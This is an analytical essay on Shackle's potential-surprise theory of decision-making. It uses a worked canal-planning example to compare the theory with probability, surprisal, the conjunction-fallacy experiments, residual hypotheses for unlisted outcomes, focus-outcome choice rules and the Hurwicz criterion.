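His last theorem is that she must attach some surprise to the prospect that the answer to one question will make her less surprised by an answer to another. Here, only collapse would lower her grade for bankruptcy, from 0.5 to 0.1, and collapse itself has grade 0.8. A small gain, the only outcome she finds perfectly possible, would raise her grade for bankruptcy to 0.6.

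As with "or", the rule does not accumulate grades. A story of ten steps, each with grade 0.5 given the steps before it, has grade 0.5 as a whole, though most people would find it harder to believe than its first step.

The larger problem is that Shackle used y(B given A) without defining it, and the rule for "and" doesn't determine its value. Suppose the planner knows only that collapse has grade 0.8 and that "collapse and bankruptcy" also has grade 0.8. Then any grade from 0 to 0.8 for bankruptcy given collapse satisfies the rule, because the larger number is 0.8 in every case. If the fisheries did collapse, she couldn't work out from her existing grades how surprised to be by a bankruptcy. The seventh postulate only sets an upper limit. Spohn's ranking functions solve this problem by defining conditional grades through subtraction.

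### Felt surprise, low probability and surprisal

Potential surprise differs from the surprise someone feels when the outcome occurs. If the planner grades collapse at 0.8 today and then watches the catch shrink for ten years, the eventual collapse won't surprise her, but that doesn't make today's grade wrong. Her later reaction would also be a poor check on the grade. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* cites research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one saw it coming, as a reason to suspect that people are less surprised than they should be.

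Felt surprise also depends on whether people can make sense of what happened. *Making sense of surprise* reports experiments in which participants rated the surprise and the probability of outcomes that confirmed or contradicted an expectation. They found an unexpected outcome less surprising when the scenario included an event that helped cause it. This is compatible with Shackle's theory if they took the event as given and rated the outcome on that condition, but not if they treated the event as another uncertain part of the story, because adding a part can never lower the degree of potential surprise.

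An improbable outcome need not have any potential surprise. Take a fair lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. Someone with no reason to distinguish between the tickets assigns the same potential surprise to each one winning. The ninth postulate requires at least one of these values to be zero, so they all are. That seems right for a stranger's ticket, since some ticket has to win. But a woman who wins with her only ticket will be astonished, and she could have predicted that. So either potential surprise is not the feeling she expects to have, or that feeling doesn't obey the postulates. This is less of a problem for Spohn's view that the measure grades disbelief than for Shackle's appeal to a feeling, because she has no reason to disbelieve that her ticket will win while leaving it open for every other ticket.

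Information theory has its own measure of surprise, surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The first version of the canal probabilities gives the following values:

| Proposition | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.3 |
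| Small gain | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Decline | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.4 |
| Collapse | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.8 |
| Some harm | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.4 |

Surprisal is probability on another scale, so it still depends on probabilities adding. Harm has a lower surprisal than either decline or collapse because its probability is the sum of theirs, and it has the same surprisal as a large gain. In potential surprise, harm is as surprising as decline and more surprising than a large gain. The most probable outcome still has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, because only an outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Spreading probability evenly over more outcomes also raises the surprisal of each, from 2 bits for four outcomes to 10 bits for 1,024, while Shackle's ignorant planner assigns every outcome zero potential surprise, however many there are.

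The two measures nearly agree when one outcome is far more probable than the others. If decline had probability 0.2 and collapse only 0.0002, the surprisal of harm would be 2.320 bits, against 2.322 for decline alone, so taking the smaller grade would be almost exactly right. This method is inaccurate when the harm consists of several outcomes of similar probability, as with the twenty small risks.

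### Whether people's judgements obey the postulates

If potential surprise describes how people think, their judgements should follow Shackle's rules at least roughly. J. L. Ford and Sudip Ghose made what they called a preliminary experimental assessment of his axioms in 1994, and presented further experimental evidence on possibility, potential surprise, probability and belief in *The Primitive Uncertainty Construct* (1998). Psychologists have studied the rule for "and" through a well-known error, the conjunction fallacy.

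The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by likelihood. The vast majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" above "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging by how well a statement matches the description.

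The ranking also breaks Shackle's rule. If being a bank teller has grade 0.7 and being a feminist given that she is a bank teller has grade 0.1, the combination has grade 0.7. Its grade can equal the grade for "bank teller" but never fall below it. His theory alone therefore doesn't predict the fallacy.

Potential surprise theory predicts that judgements about B given A should have more influence on the combined judgement when A and B are negatively related, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's account implies the opposite. If B fits well with A, y(B given A) is low, so y(A) usually decides the result. If B fits badly with A, y(B given A) is high and usually decides it.

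In *Conditional probabilities, potential surprise, and the conjunction fallacy*, Fisk and Pidgeon (1998) compared the two predictions in two experiments with 12 scenarios. They used regression to estimate how strongly people's judgements of the conditional event influenced their probability for the combination. In all 12 scenarios, the influence was greater when the relationship was negative, as Shackle's theory predicts. A positive relationship made the fallacy more common, but its strength had no direct effect.

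The result of twelve out of twelve favours Shackle over Tversky and Kahneman more clearly than over ordinary probability. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, give the example of a football game that needs two boys, one of whom turns up 20 percent of the time and the other 85 percent. If they turn up independently, the chance of a game is 0.20 × 0.85 = 17 percent. Raising the first boy's chance by ten percentage points would add 8.5 points to the chance of a game, while raising the second boy's by ten would add only 2. So someone who multiplied the probabilities correctly would also respond mostly to the less likely event. Because Fisk and Pidgeon's participants estimated probabilities, the experiments tested grades of surprise only indirectly.

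Later work by Fisk and colleagues distinguishes better between the theories. They propose that most people estimate "A and B" by starting from the less likely part and adjusting up or down almost at random, and "A or B" by doing the same from the more likely part. In the first of their two studies, a convenience sample of 80 participants judged statements about Linda and other fictional people.

Probability theory requires the probability of "and" to be as far below that of the less likely event as the probability of "or" is above that of the more likely one. In the football example, "both boys come" is 3 points below the less likely boy's 20 percent, and "at least one comes" is 3 points above the more likely boy's 85 percent. In the participants' estimates, the two gaps were unrelated. Shackle's rules would make both gaps zero, since "and" has the grade of the more surprising part (if neither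 boy's coming affects the other's) and "or" has the grade of the less surprising one. People's estimates therefore look like the results of his rules with a lot of noise added, and the conjunction fallacy occurs when the noise pushes the estimate for "and" upwards.

Fisk and colleagues attribute the pattern to experience rather than surprise. In their view, people learn that the less likely part usually decides whether both things happen, and the resulting estimates are good enough for everyday purposes. There are other explanations, and *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that none is generally accepted yet. Even if most people do reason in Shackle's way, the twenty small risks to the fisheries show that they could be making a mistake.

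*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that asked some participants for extreme but still probable values and others for surprising values. The second group gave more extreme values. Derbyshire acknowledges that the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory, and a more extreme value is not necessarily more accurate. But a canal planner who wants her advisers to consider a collapse of the fisheries may do better to ask them what would surprise them.

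## Outcomes nobody has listed

Asking people what would surprise them may add outcomes to a list, but it can't show that the list is complete. So far we have assumed that digging the canal can end in only four ways. We now drop that assumption because the planner could never know it was true.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences. They imagined a critic who objects that the full list of scenarios is infinite, so every analysis must leave some out, and who worries about "those you haven't thought of". They responded by adding a category for all scenarios not on the list. Shackle had already proposed such a category, which he called the residual hypothesis, but he thought it worked only with a non-additive measure of uncertainty.

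### The argument from incomplete lists

Shackle's argument, as Derbyshire presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can know that a list of outcomes is complete.
2. Probabilities require a complete list, so an analyst has to add a residual hypothesis.
3. Nobody can say what probability the residual hypothesis deserves, because nobody knows what it contains.
4. If she gives it too little probability to cover the new outcomes that emerge, she has to take the difference from the outcomes already listed.
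5. With a non-additive measure, such as potential surprise, she can grade a new outcome without changing the other grades.

Lists of outcomes are almost certainly incomplete. Some outcomes are already possible but unknown to the analyst, and others become possible only because of what people do later, including in response to her analysis. Shackle called what we don't know "unknowledge" and thought it predominated in many decisions, if not all. Derbyshire contrasts this view with Savage's theory, which applies to a "small world" where unlisted outcomes are negligible.

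Not knowing all the possible outcomes is a different problem from not knowing their probabilities. Svetlova and van Elst point out that many of Savage's critics replaced his single probability function with a set of functions, or with a possibility measure, but still assumed that the person could list every relevant state of the world. A new measure does not solve the problem of unlisted outcomes by itself, so Shackle needed the residual hypothesis as much as Kaplan and Garrick did.

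It is less clear whether probabilities require a complete list. "The fisheries collapse" and "the fisheries do not collapse" together cover every possibility, so the planner can give collapse a probability of 0.10 and leave the other 0.90 undivided. Derbyshire's 2016 paper claims that we can't define the probability of any outcome unless we can define the whole set in advance, though Derbyshire later concedes that the planner can do this. But she can't calculate an expected utility from that probability alone. She would also need a utility for "no collapse", which depends on what else could happen, so for that she does need the list.

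Kaplan and Garrick acknowledged that it is difficult to assign a probability to the residual hypothesis. Shackle called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that adding a residual solves the problem of unlisted outcomes. In his view, someone who adds one merely admits that she has no grounds for thinking her list complete.

The planner could give the residual a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the range is 0 to 0.30 and she divides the rest as in the first version of the canal table, the probability of collapse is between 0.07 and 0.10, which is still informative. But if she claims to know nothing about the residual, its range is 0 to 1, and the lower probability of every listed outcome is 0.

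### The yellow ball

Derbyshire takes an example from a 2014 paper by Alberto Feduzi and Jochen Runde. A woman believes that an urn contains only red and black balls, and she draws balls from it to estimate the proportion of red. After a while she draws a yellow one.

The usual rule for learning with probabilities is conditionalization. When she learns E, her new probability for any proposition A becomes

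P(A and E) / P(E)

If she gave a yellow ball a probability of 0, both numbers are 0 and the division has no answer. She has to start again with a new list of colours and new initial probabilities, and do the same whenever another unexpected colour turns up.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical impossibility or certainty. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". If the woman had followed the rule, she would have reserved some probability for other colours.

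Suppose she has drawn 10 red balls and 9 black ones. She adds one imaginary ball for each colour she knows and one for all unknown colours together, and uses the resulting proportions as her probabilities for the next draw. Red gets 11/22, black gets 10/22 and an unknown colour gets 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Then she draws the yellow ball. Yellow now has one real ball and one imaginary ball, and she keeps an imaginary ball for colours still unknown. Her probabilities become 11/24 for red, 10/24 for black, 2/24 for yellow and 1/24 for anything else. She has added yellow without starting again, and the ratio of red to black is still 11 to 10.

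This goes beyond conditionalization, because she has added a new category. The size of the reserve is arbitrary. If she had set aside five imaginary balls for unknown colours, the probability of a new colour before the yellow ball would have been 5/26, or about 19 percent. After a thousand draws without a new colour, the size would hardly matter, since both reserves would give less than 1 percent. But the canal planner can't make a thousand draws, so her initial reserve matters much more.

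### Making room for a new outcome

Suppose the planner gives the residual hypothesis a probability of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 among the four listed outcomes in the same proportions as in the first version. She also gives the residual hypothesis zero potential surprise, because she knows of nothing that would prevent an unforeseen outcome.

A biologist then warns her that the mixed water could support an algal bloom. For simplicity, we treat the bloom as a fifth outcome that excludes the others. The planner gives it a probability of 0.15. She is no more confident than before that her list is complete, so she leaves the residual at 0.05. The original four outcomes must now share 0.80, and she multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

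| Outcome of digging | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s2: small gain | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| s3: fisheries decline | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Algal bloom | not listed | 0.15 | not listed | 0.5 |
| Residual hypothesis | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

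None of the existing surprise grades changes. Derbyshire worries that when probabilities shrink like this, policymakers will pay less attention to outcomes with terrible consequences. The probability of collapse has fallen from 9.5 to 8 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the fish. If the ministry discusses only outcomes with a probability of at least 9 percent, it will stop discussing collapse. If ten new outcomes each shrank the existing probabilities by the same factor, the probability of collapse would fall from 9.5 to about 1.7 percent.

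However, the cut-off causes most of this problem. A planner who reads the whole table won't be reassured, because the probability of a listed harm has risen from 0.285 to 0.39. The probabilities of the original outcomes have also kept their ratios, so collapse is still half as probable as decline. A cut-off can cause the same problem on a scale of surprise. If the ministry ignored everything graded above 0.7, it would never have discussed collapse.

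It is also reasonable for the old probabilities to fall when a new hypothesis appears. Suppose a detective suspects the butler or the cook, and then learns that the gardener had a key. He should be less confident that the butler did it, although he has learned nothing new about the butler. Derbyshire reports Shackle's view that a new hypothesis doesn't affect the possibility of the existing ones in the person's mind. That is true in the sense that thinking of a bloom doesn't make collapse any harder to bring about.

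Shackle's measure gives the same result if we look at belief as well as surprise. Suppose the detective would be surprised to degree 0 if the butler were guilty and to degree 0.6 if the cook were. He then believes to degree 0.6 that the butler did it. If he adds the gardener with zero surprise, the butler's surprise grade stays at zero, but the detective's belief that the butler did it falls from 0.6 to 0. So a new hypothesis can weaken existing beliefs even when the measure is not additive. The planner's beliefs in the table stay the same only because the residual hypothesis had already reduced them to zero.

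### Growing awareness

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived the rule of multiplying all the old probabilities by the same factor from axioms about a person's preferences before and after she becomes aware of something new. They called it "reverse Bayesianism" because in ordinary conditionalization a person removes the outcomes she has ruled out and scales up the rest, while here she adds outcomes and scales down the old ones. Both methods keep the ratios between the probabilities they scale. The ratios don't determine how much probability the new outcome should get, so the planner still has to choose the 0.15 herself.

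Keeping the ratios is right only if the news doesn't affect how the old outcomes compare. Suppose the planner also learns from the biologist's warning that the engineers modelled the salt but forgot about living things. The planner should then make collapse more probable relative to a large gain, as well as adding the bloom. Derbyshire similarly says that the potential surprise grades of known outcomes may need revising if the new information affects the reasoning behind them. The two approaches therefore give nearly the same advice about the old outcomes, which is to keep their order unless there is a reason to change it.

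A Bayesian can also look for evidence about how large the reserve should be. The planner could go through past assessments of large water projects and count how many missed a major effect. If, say, 12 out of 40 did, a reserve of 0.30 would be easier to defend than one of 0.05. She can do this without describing the missing outcomes, because she is estimating how reliable such lists are. But she has to decide which projects are similar enough to count and what makes an effect major, and she still wouldn't know whether the canal's missing outcome would be a harm or a benefit.

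### What the residual hypothesis costs Shackle

Under Shackle's postulates, a planner believes in an outcome only to the degree that its least surprising rival would surprise her. The residual hypothesis, that something not on her list will happen, is a rival of every listed outcome. If it has zero potential surprise, she can't believe in any listed outcome to any degree. She also can't believe to any degree that the actual outcome will be somewhere on the list, because the residual hypothesis is the only alternative to the whole list.

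This follows from one of Shackle's own theorems. Here is how the residual affects the original four-outcome list, for three of its possible grades:

| Grade of the residual hypothesis | Belief in a small gain | Belief in a small or large gain | Belief that the list is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At 0.5, the planner has the same beliefs about gains as when we assumed the list was complete. At 0, she loses all of them. She still disbelieves collapse to degree 0.8, but she has no belief about which outcome to expect, or even about whether there will be a gain of either size.

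A follower of Shackle might call this honest, since perhaps the planner shouldn't believe that there will be a gain if she really has no reason to rule out an unforeseen outcome. But the same reasoning applies to almost every practical decision. Someone who always gives the residual zero surprise can't believe that a shop will be open tomorrow if she also admits that something she hasn't thought of might happen. Derbyshire himself warns that an analysis loses credibility if it draws the bounds of the possible too broadly.

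If the planner gives the residual a positive grade instead, she has to decide which grade it deserves, just as she would have to decide its probability, which Shackle thought nobody could do. She can also get the grade wrong, much as she could get a probability wrong. By the rule for "or", the residual hypothesis has the grade of its least surprising outcome. Suppose she grades the residual at 0.5, then hears about the algal bloom and decides that a bloom would surprise her only to degree 0.2. The 0.5 was too high, and her belief in a gain of either size falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Zero is the only grade that no discovery can show to be too high, but it leaves her with no beliefs about which listed outcome will happen.

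Potential surprise keeps one advantage over probability, because unlisted outcomes don't have to share a fixed reserve. A residual graded at 0.5 can cover twenty new outcomes as easily as one, provided none is graded below 0.5, whereas a reserve of 0.05 probability would have to be divided among all twenty. But small risks don't add up on the surprise scale, so the grades alone give a planner no more reason to worry after discovering twenty dangers than after discovering one.

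### Whether people underrate the catch-all

There is some psychological evidence that analysts will reserve too little probability for outcomes they haven't listed. Derbyshire cites a 1994 paper by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler for what later writers call catch-all underestimation bias, the tendency to give a broad category a lower probability than the total one would give to its parts. Someone might say she has a 20 percent chance of being delayed tomorrow, but give 10 percent each to oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and stopping to talk to a friend.

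Even if only one of these causes can happen, we can't tell from the inconsistency which figures are wrong. She may have underestimated the chance of a delay, or overestimated each cause once somebody mentioned it. She can also think of the causes when prompted, which nobody can do for outcomes that are unknown. But if people neglect causes they could easily have named, they will probably neglect unknown ones too.

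Grading by surprise does not obviously protect against this bias. If the planner can't think of anything missing from her list, she may well give the residual a high grade of surprise, and so believe too firmly that one of the listed outcomes will occur.

### The 2025 scenario trial

The randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question affects how wide a range people consider. In 2021 they recruited 264 university graduates online. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes that might push two quantities up or down: the monthly number of COVID-19 deaths in England, which had been 2,989 that August, and the median UK house price, then £264,244. Participants gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for house prices a year later. One group gave "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and a third "probable" values.

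The researchers compared the gap between the high and low values. They also varied whether the diagram was simple or complex, which made no significant difference overall. The average gaps were:

| Wording | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
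| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The result is clear for house prices, where the "surprising" gap was more than twice the "probable" one, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. For deaths the difference was only 0.33 standard deviations, and a few very large answers probably account for much of it. Among people who saw the simple diagram and gave "surprising" values, the standard deviation was 124,269, about three times the average gap. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" gap was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one.

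The words "plausible" and "probable" produced fairly similar answers. The gap for "plausible" was 0.27 standard deviations wider for house prices, but not significantly wider for deaths. This is awkward for scenario planners, who often ask for plausible outcomes because they want people to think beyond the probable ones.

Derbyshire and colleagues describe the "probable" group as giving values that were "extreme, yet still probable", but the question asked only for a "probable" high or low value. It is not very remarkable that people give more unusual numbers when asked for surprising ones. The trial also didn't measure accuracy, and anyone can widen a range by guessing wildly. The participants weren't experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days.

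The trial is even weaker evidence about unlisted outcomes. The researchers supplied both the quantity and its causes, so participants only had to consider more extreme values. A canal planner could consider any value for the fish catch, however extreme, without thinking of an algal bloom.

Derbyshire nevertheless considers the search for new possibilities central to Shackle's approach. He borrows the example of a self-driving car whose brakes fail near a busy crossing. The car can either hit the pedestrians or crash into a wall and kill its passengers. A person with enough time would look for a third option instead of calculating which of these two was better. Expected utility theory ranks options that someone has already thought of, and neither it nor Shackle's postulates include a method for finding others.

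A Bayesian can also ask her advisers what would surprise them, add their answers to her list and give each one a probability. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that risk assessors should move as many possibilities as they can out of the "other" category, because people who know the category exists can still be surprised by what was in it. This is a reason for the planner to look for the algal bloom, whether she then gives it a probability or a grade of surprise.

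## Choosing by the most striking gain and loss

Once the canal planner has graded the outcomes on her list, she still has to decide whether to dig. She can't use grades of surprise in place of probabilities in the expected-utility formula, because they don't sum to 1 and an outcome with a higher grade should get less weight. Shackle proposed that for each option she find the one gain and the one loss that most hold her attention, which he called the focus outcomes. She then compares the options by these pairs alone, instead of averaging all the outcomes.

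### Finding the focus outcomes

In Shackle's theory, an imagined outcome holds a planner's attention more strongly when the gain or loss is larger and when the outcome would be less surprising. His ascendancy function combines size and surprise into one number for this strength. An outcome has no ascendancy if it would leave the planner neither better nor worse off, or if she has ruled it out completely.

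Shackle did not give the function a formula. To work through the canal, we assume a simple linear one:

ascendancy = size × (1 − surprise)

With the four-outcome list and the planner's original grades, this gives:

| Outcome of digging | Payoff | Potential surprise | Ascendancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | +100 | 0.3 | 70 |
| s2: small gain | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| s3: fisheries decline | −40 | 0.4 | 24 |
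| s4: fisheries collapse | −200 | 0.8 | 40 |

The focus gain is +100 and the focus loss is −200. The planner finds a collapse much harder to believe than a decline, but a collapse is five times as bad, so it holds her attention more.

If payoffs can take any value, she can draw potential surprise as a curve over them. Kwak explains that each focus outcome lies where this curve just touches the highest contour of equal ascendancy it reaches. Suppose that gains up to 20 are perfectly possible, and surprise then rises steadily to 1 at a gain of 220. A gain of x above 20 has a surprise grade of (x − 20)/200, so its ascendancy is x × (220 − x)/200. This is largest at x = 110, where the grade is 0.45 and the ascendancy is 60.5. Smaller gains are easier to believe but less exciting, and larger ones are too hard to believe.

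### Comparing the pairs

For digging, the planner now has a gain of 100 with grade 0.3 and a loss of 200 with grade 0.8. Shackle reduced these four numbers to two by replacing each focus outcome with one that has the same ascendancy but zero surprise. He called the replacements the standardised focus gain and standardised focus loss. Under our formula, an outcome with zero surprise has an ascendancy equal to its size, so the standardised gain is 70 and the standardised loss is 40. A perfectly possible gain of 70 would hold her attention as much as the less believable gain of 100.

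She then ranks the options on what Shackle called a gambler-preference map, a graph with the standardised gain on one axis and the standardised loss on the other. Curves on the map join points she finds equally good. Digging is the point (70, 40), and waiting is (0, 0).

The simplest map has straight lines, which is again our assumption. Suppose the planner wants at least k units of gain for every unit of loss, so that an option's score is

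standardised gain − k × standardised loss

If k is 1.5, digging scores 70 − 60 = 10 and she digs. (This equals the expected utility in the first version of the canal table only by coincidence.) If k is 2, digging scores 70 − 80 = −10 and she waits. So the decision depends on k, which describes her attitude to losses.

The choice also depends on the ascendancy function. Suppose the planner's attention falls off faster as outcomes get harder to believe, so that ascendancy is size × (1 − surprise)². The four outcomes now score 49, 20, 14.4 and 8. The decline replaces the collapse as her focus loss, and even with k at 2, digging scores 49 − 2 × 14.4, or about 20. Her grades and map are the same as before, but she now digs without considering the collapse.

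### Rescaling the grades

Squaring all the grades does not change the planner's beliefs, but it can reverse her decision. The grade of the large gain falls to 0.09 and that of the collapse to 0.64. If she keeps the linear formula, the standardised pair changes from (70, 40) to (91, 72), and with k at 1.5 digging scores −17 instead of 10.

Kwak traces this kind of difficulty to C. F. Carter, who published a revised version of Shackle's theory in 1953, and its solution to a 1957 note by W. M. Gorman. The solution is to rewrite the ascendancy function to match whenever someone rescales the payoffs or the grades. If the planner squares the grades, for example, she should use size × (1 − √surprise), which restores the original scores.

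So the theory can work with ordinal grades, but the planner needs more than these grades to make a decision. She also has to judge which of two outcomes holds her attention more when they differ in both size and surprise, such as a small loss that is easy to believe and a large one that is hard to believe. Until she has made such comparisons, a grade of 0.8 has no definite effect on her choice.

### Katzner's version

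Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wrote about Shackle's theory in 1958, found its formal structure descriptive and not very rigorous. Donald Katzner rebuilt it from the 1980s onwards. Besides the three conditions on potential surprise described earlier, he restated the choice rule as a sequence of functions, which Kwak sets out:

1. The chooser lists her available actions and the future states she can imagine.
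2. A payoff function gives the result of each action in each state.
3. A potential surprise function grades the states, and so also the payoffs.
4. An attractiveness function, which is Shackle's ascendancy function under another name, picks out one gain and one loss for each action.
5. A decision index turns those two payoffs and their two grades into a single number, and she takes the action with the highest number.

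The decision index replaces both the conversion to zero surprise and the gambler-preference map. For the canal, it is a function of the four numbers 100, 0.3, 200 and 0.8. Our own rule is one special case:

100 × (1 − 0.3) − k × 200 × (1 − 0.8)

Katzner's version makes clear what the chooser has to supply. But he leaves the attractiveness function and the decision index so general that they don't determine a choice until somebody specifies them, and we have just seen that different specifications can reverse the decision.

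Kwak adds that the theory doesn't really describe narrowing one's attention, because the planner has to score all four outcomes to find the two most striking, and so has already considered the ones she then ignores. Kwak therefore prefers to speak of an outcome's "importance", and describes four attitudes a person could take to losses. In one, a small loss counts for more if she firmly expects it, because she can prepare for it. In another, which Kwak calls paranoid, a large loss counts for more the harder it is to believe. Shackle himself holds that a loss matters more if it is both large and believable.

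Instead of using Katzner's index, Kwak treats each option's two scores as the ends of an interval. The option's value is the gap between the ends minus a penalty that depends on the lower end. A worse loss widens the gap, so it makes the option look better unless the penalty grows faster than the gap.

### Improvements that don't count

Economists in the 1950s and 1960s objected that Shackle's rule ignores too much information. Suppose the engineers find a way to raise the small gain from +20 to +65 and to prevent any loss from a decline in the fisheries. The improved canal is better in two outcomes and worse in none. The ascendancy of its small gain is now 65, which is still less than 70, so the focus outcomes remain +100 and −200. The planner therefore has to rank the improved canal equal to the original and would have no reason to pay even a small amount for the improvement. By contrast,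 its expected utility under the first version of the probabilities rises from 10 to 36.

At least she will never rank the improved canal below the original, because raising a gain can't reduce the highest ascendancy among the gains, and shrinking a loss can't increase the highest among the losses. She could also break the tie by comparing the next most striking outcomes. But then a third design that only raised the large gain from 100 to 101 would beat the improved canal, because she would compare the other outcomes only in a tie.

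The residual hypothesis covers outcomes nobody has thought of. These have no stated payoffs, so the ascendancy function can't score them. A decision-maker can give the residual hypothesis zero surprise and still choose as if her list of outcomes were complete. Expected utility has the same problem, so Shackle's argument about incomplete lists is no reason to prefer his choice rule.

The rule also depends on where she draws the line between gains and losses, as Kwak notes. So far she has measured every payoff from the result of waiting. If she measures from last year's better catch instead, every payoff is 20 lower. Waiting is now a loss of 20 with zero surprise. The large gain falls to 80, with an ascendancy of 56, and the collapse becomes a loss of 220, with an ascendancy of 44. With k at 2, waiting scores −40 and digging scores 56 − 88 = −32, so she digs, whereas with the earlier baseline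 and the same k she waited. Subtracting 20 from every payoff does not change an expected-utility comparison, because both options fall by 20.

People do seem to treat losses and gains differently, and prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose, also relies on a reference point. Using a reference point may therefore make Shackle's rule a better description of behaviour. It is a drawback in advice to a planner, because the canal will have the same effects whichever year she compares them with.

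### Why anyone would diversify

Critics also objected that the rule can't properly explain why investors spread their money. Suppose an investor has 100 to put into two ventures. Each will make either a 50 percent profit or a 40 percent loss. Neither result would surprise her, and she could learn nothing about one venture from the result of the other.

If she puts everything into one venture, her focus outcomes are +50 and −40. If she puts half into each, she gains 50 if both succeed, loses 40 if both fail, and gains 5 if only one succeeds. By Shackle's rule for "and", the grade of a double failure is the larger of the grades of the two individual failures. Both are zero, so a double failure is perfectly possible and her focus outcomes are still +50 and −40. If she chooses by focus outcomes, she therefore has no reason to split the money. Someone who gave each venture an even and independent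 chance of success would conclude that splitting the money cuts the probability of losing 40 from 1/2 to 1/4.

If the ventures differ, she may have a reason to mix a bold one with a cautious one. But if all their gains and losses have zero surprise, she never needs more than two ventures, though many real investors hold far more. We can plot each venture as a point, with its gain on one axis and its loss on the other. The point for a mixture is a weighted average of the points for the ventures in it, so the possible mixtures fill a polygon with ventures at its corners. Since she wants more gain and less loss, her best choice lies on an edge, and every point on an edge is a mixture of at most two ventures.

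The rule can explain hedging, where one venture tends to succeed when the other fails, because it would be surprising if both failed. A follower of Shackle could also say that spreading money across many ventures is pooling, which he excluded from his theory. But an investor may face this choice only once, and perhaps with everything she owns. It would be strange if a theory of such decisions did not cover the most common way of making them safer.

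### Replies and defences

Shackle refused to combine outcomes because rival hypotheses exclude one another. In a passage that Kwak quotes, he wrote that "it is a contradiction to treat them as all true together in some degree". On this view, the planner shouldn't combine a small gain with a decline in the fisheries, because she can never experience both.

This doesn't refute averaging, because an expected utility doesn't imply that all the outcomes will happen. Each outcome is a reason for or against digging, and its probability determines how much the reason counts. The argument would also rule out Shackle's own method, because the focus gain and the focus loss are mutually exclusive too. The canal can't produce both a large trade gain and a collapse, but Shackle asks the planner to balance one against the other.

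Some economists were sympathetic at first. Zappia reports that William Baumol, in a Christmas letter of 1950, asked Shackle whether people would ever understand that probability is irrelevant to a decision nobody repeats. Baumol later accepted expected utility. Ford (1985), in *Shackle's Theory of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, dates the neglect of the theory from the early 1960s. Shackle's response to his critics may partly explain this neglect. *Shackle versus Savage*, which draws on his papers in Cambridge, concludes that he neither fully understood their criticisms nor properly developed their suggestions. Some critics had suggested repairing the theory by treating the ascendancy function as a particular distortion of the weights that a person gives to outcomes.

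Recent defenders mostly argue that attention to extremes is useful. Adra (2025), in *Making Decisions When Outcomes are Irreducible*, considers systems whose behaviour nobody can predict without letting them run through every step. Adra gives the example of the smartphone, whose final form couldn't have been foreseen even by someone who knew the existing technology and consumer habits. Adra argues that when people can't predict the details, they should concentrate on large gains they might capture and large losses they might guard against, rather than on minor variations.

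That is a good reason for the planner to use a short, coarse list of outcomes. But the canal list is already short and coarse, and its two middle outcomes are not minor variations of the others. Adra also points to successful uses of virtual reality in police training and in teaching hazard assessment on construction sites, and credits them to Shackle's principles. Practising with vivid scenarios may well help people prepare, but these examples don't test whether people choose better when they compare options by only two outcomes.

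Scenario planning is a more practical precedent. Derbyshire notes that planners at Shell recognised in the 1980s that their method resembled Shackle's theory, and that Shackle saw the resemblance too. A company can learn a lot about its plans by studying one very good future and one very bad one, without having to rank the plans by those two futures alone.

Derbyshire also stresses that ascendancy is personal, because what catches one person's attention may not catch another's. This suits a theory of how people choose, but it is less clear why the planner ought to let her choice depend on what happens to catch her attention, especially since other people will bear most of the consequences.

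### The Hurwicz criterion

Shackle was not the only person around 1950 who proposed choosing by extreme outcomes. The statistician Abraham Wald suggested in 1945 that someone without meaningful probabilities should look at the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is best. For the canal, this means waiting, since 0 is better than −200. The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 proposed a weighted average of the best and worst results:

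value = α × best + (1 − α) × worst

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the chooser's optimism. Digging is worth 100α − 200(1 − α), or 300α − 200, so the planner digs if α is above 2/3.

Hurwicz meant his criterion for complete ignorance, where it nearly coincides with Shackle's rule. If every outcome has zero surprise, the focus outcomes are the largest gain and the largest loss. For options that have both, scoring by gain minus k times loss then gives the same ranking as Hurwicz's formula when k = (1 − α)/α. For example, if α is 0.4, k is 1.5.

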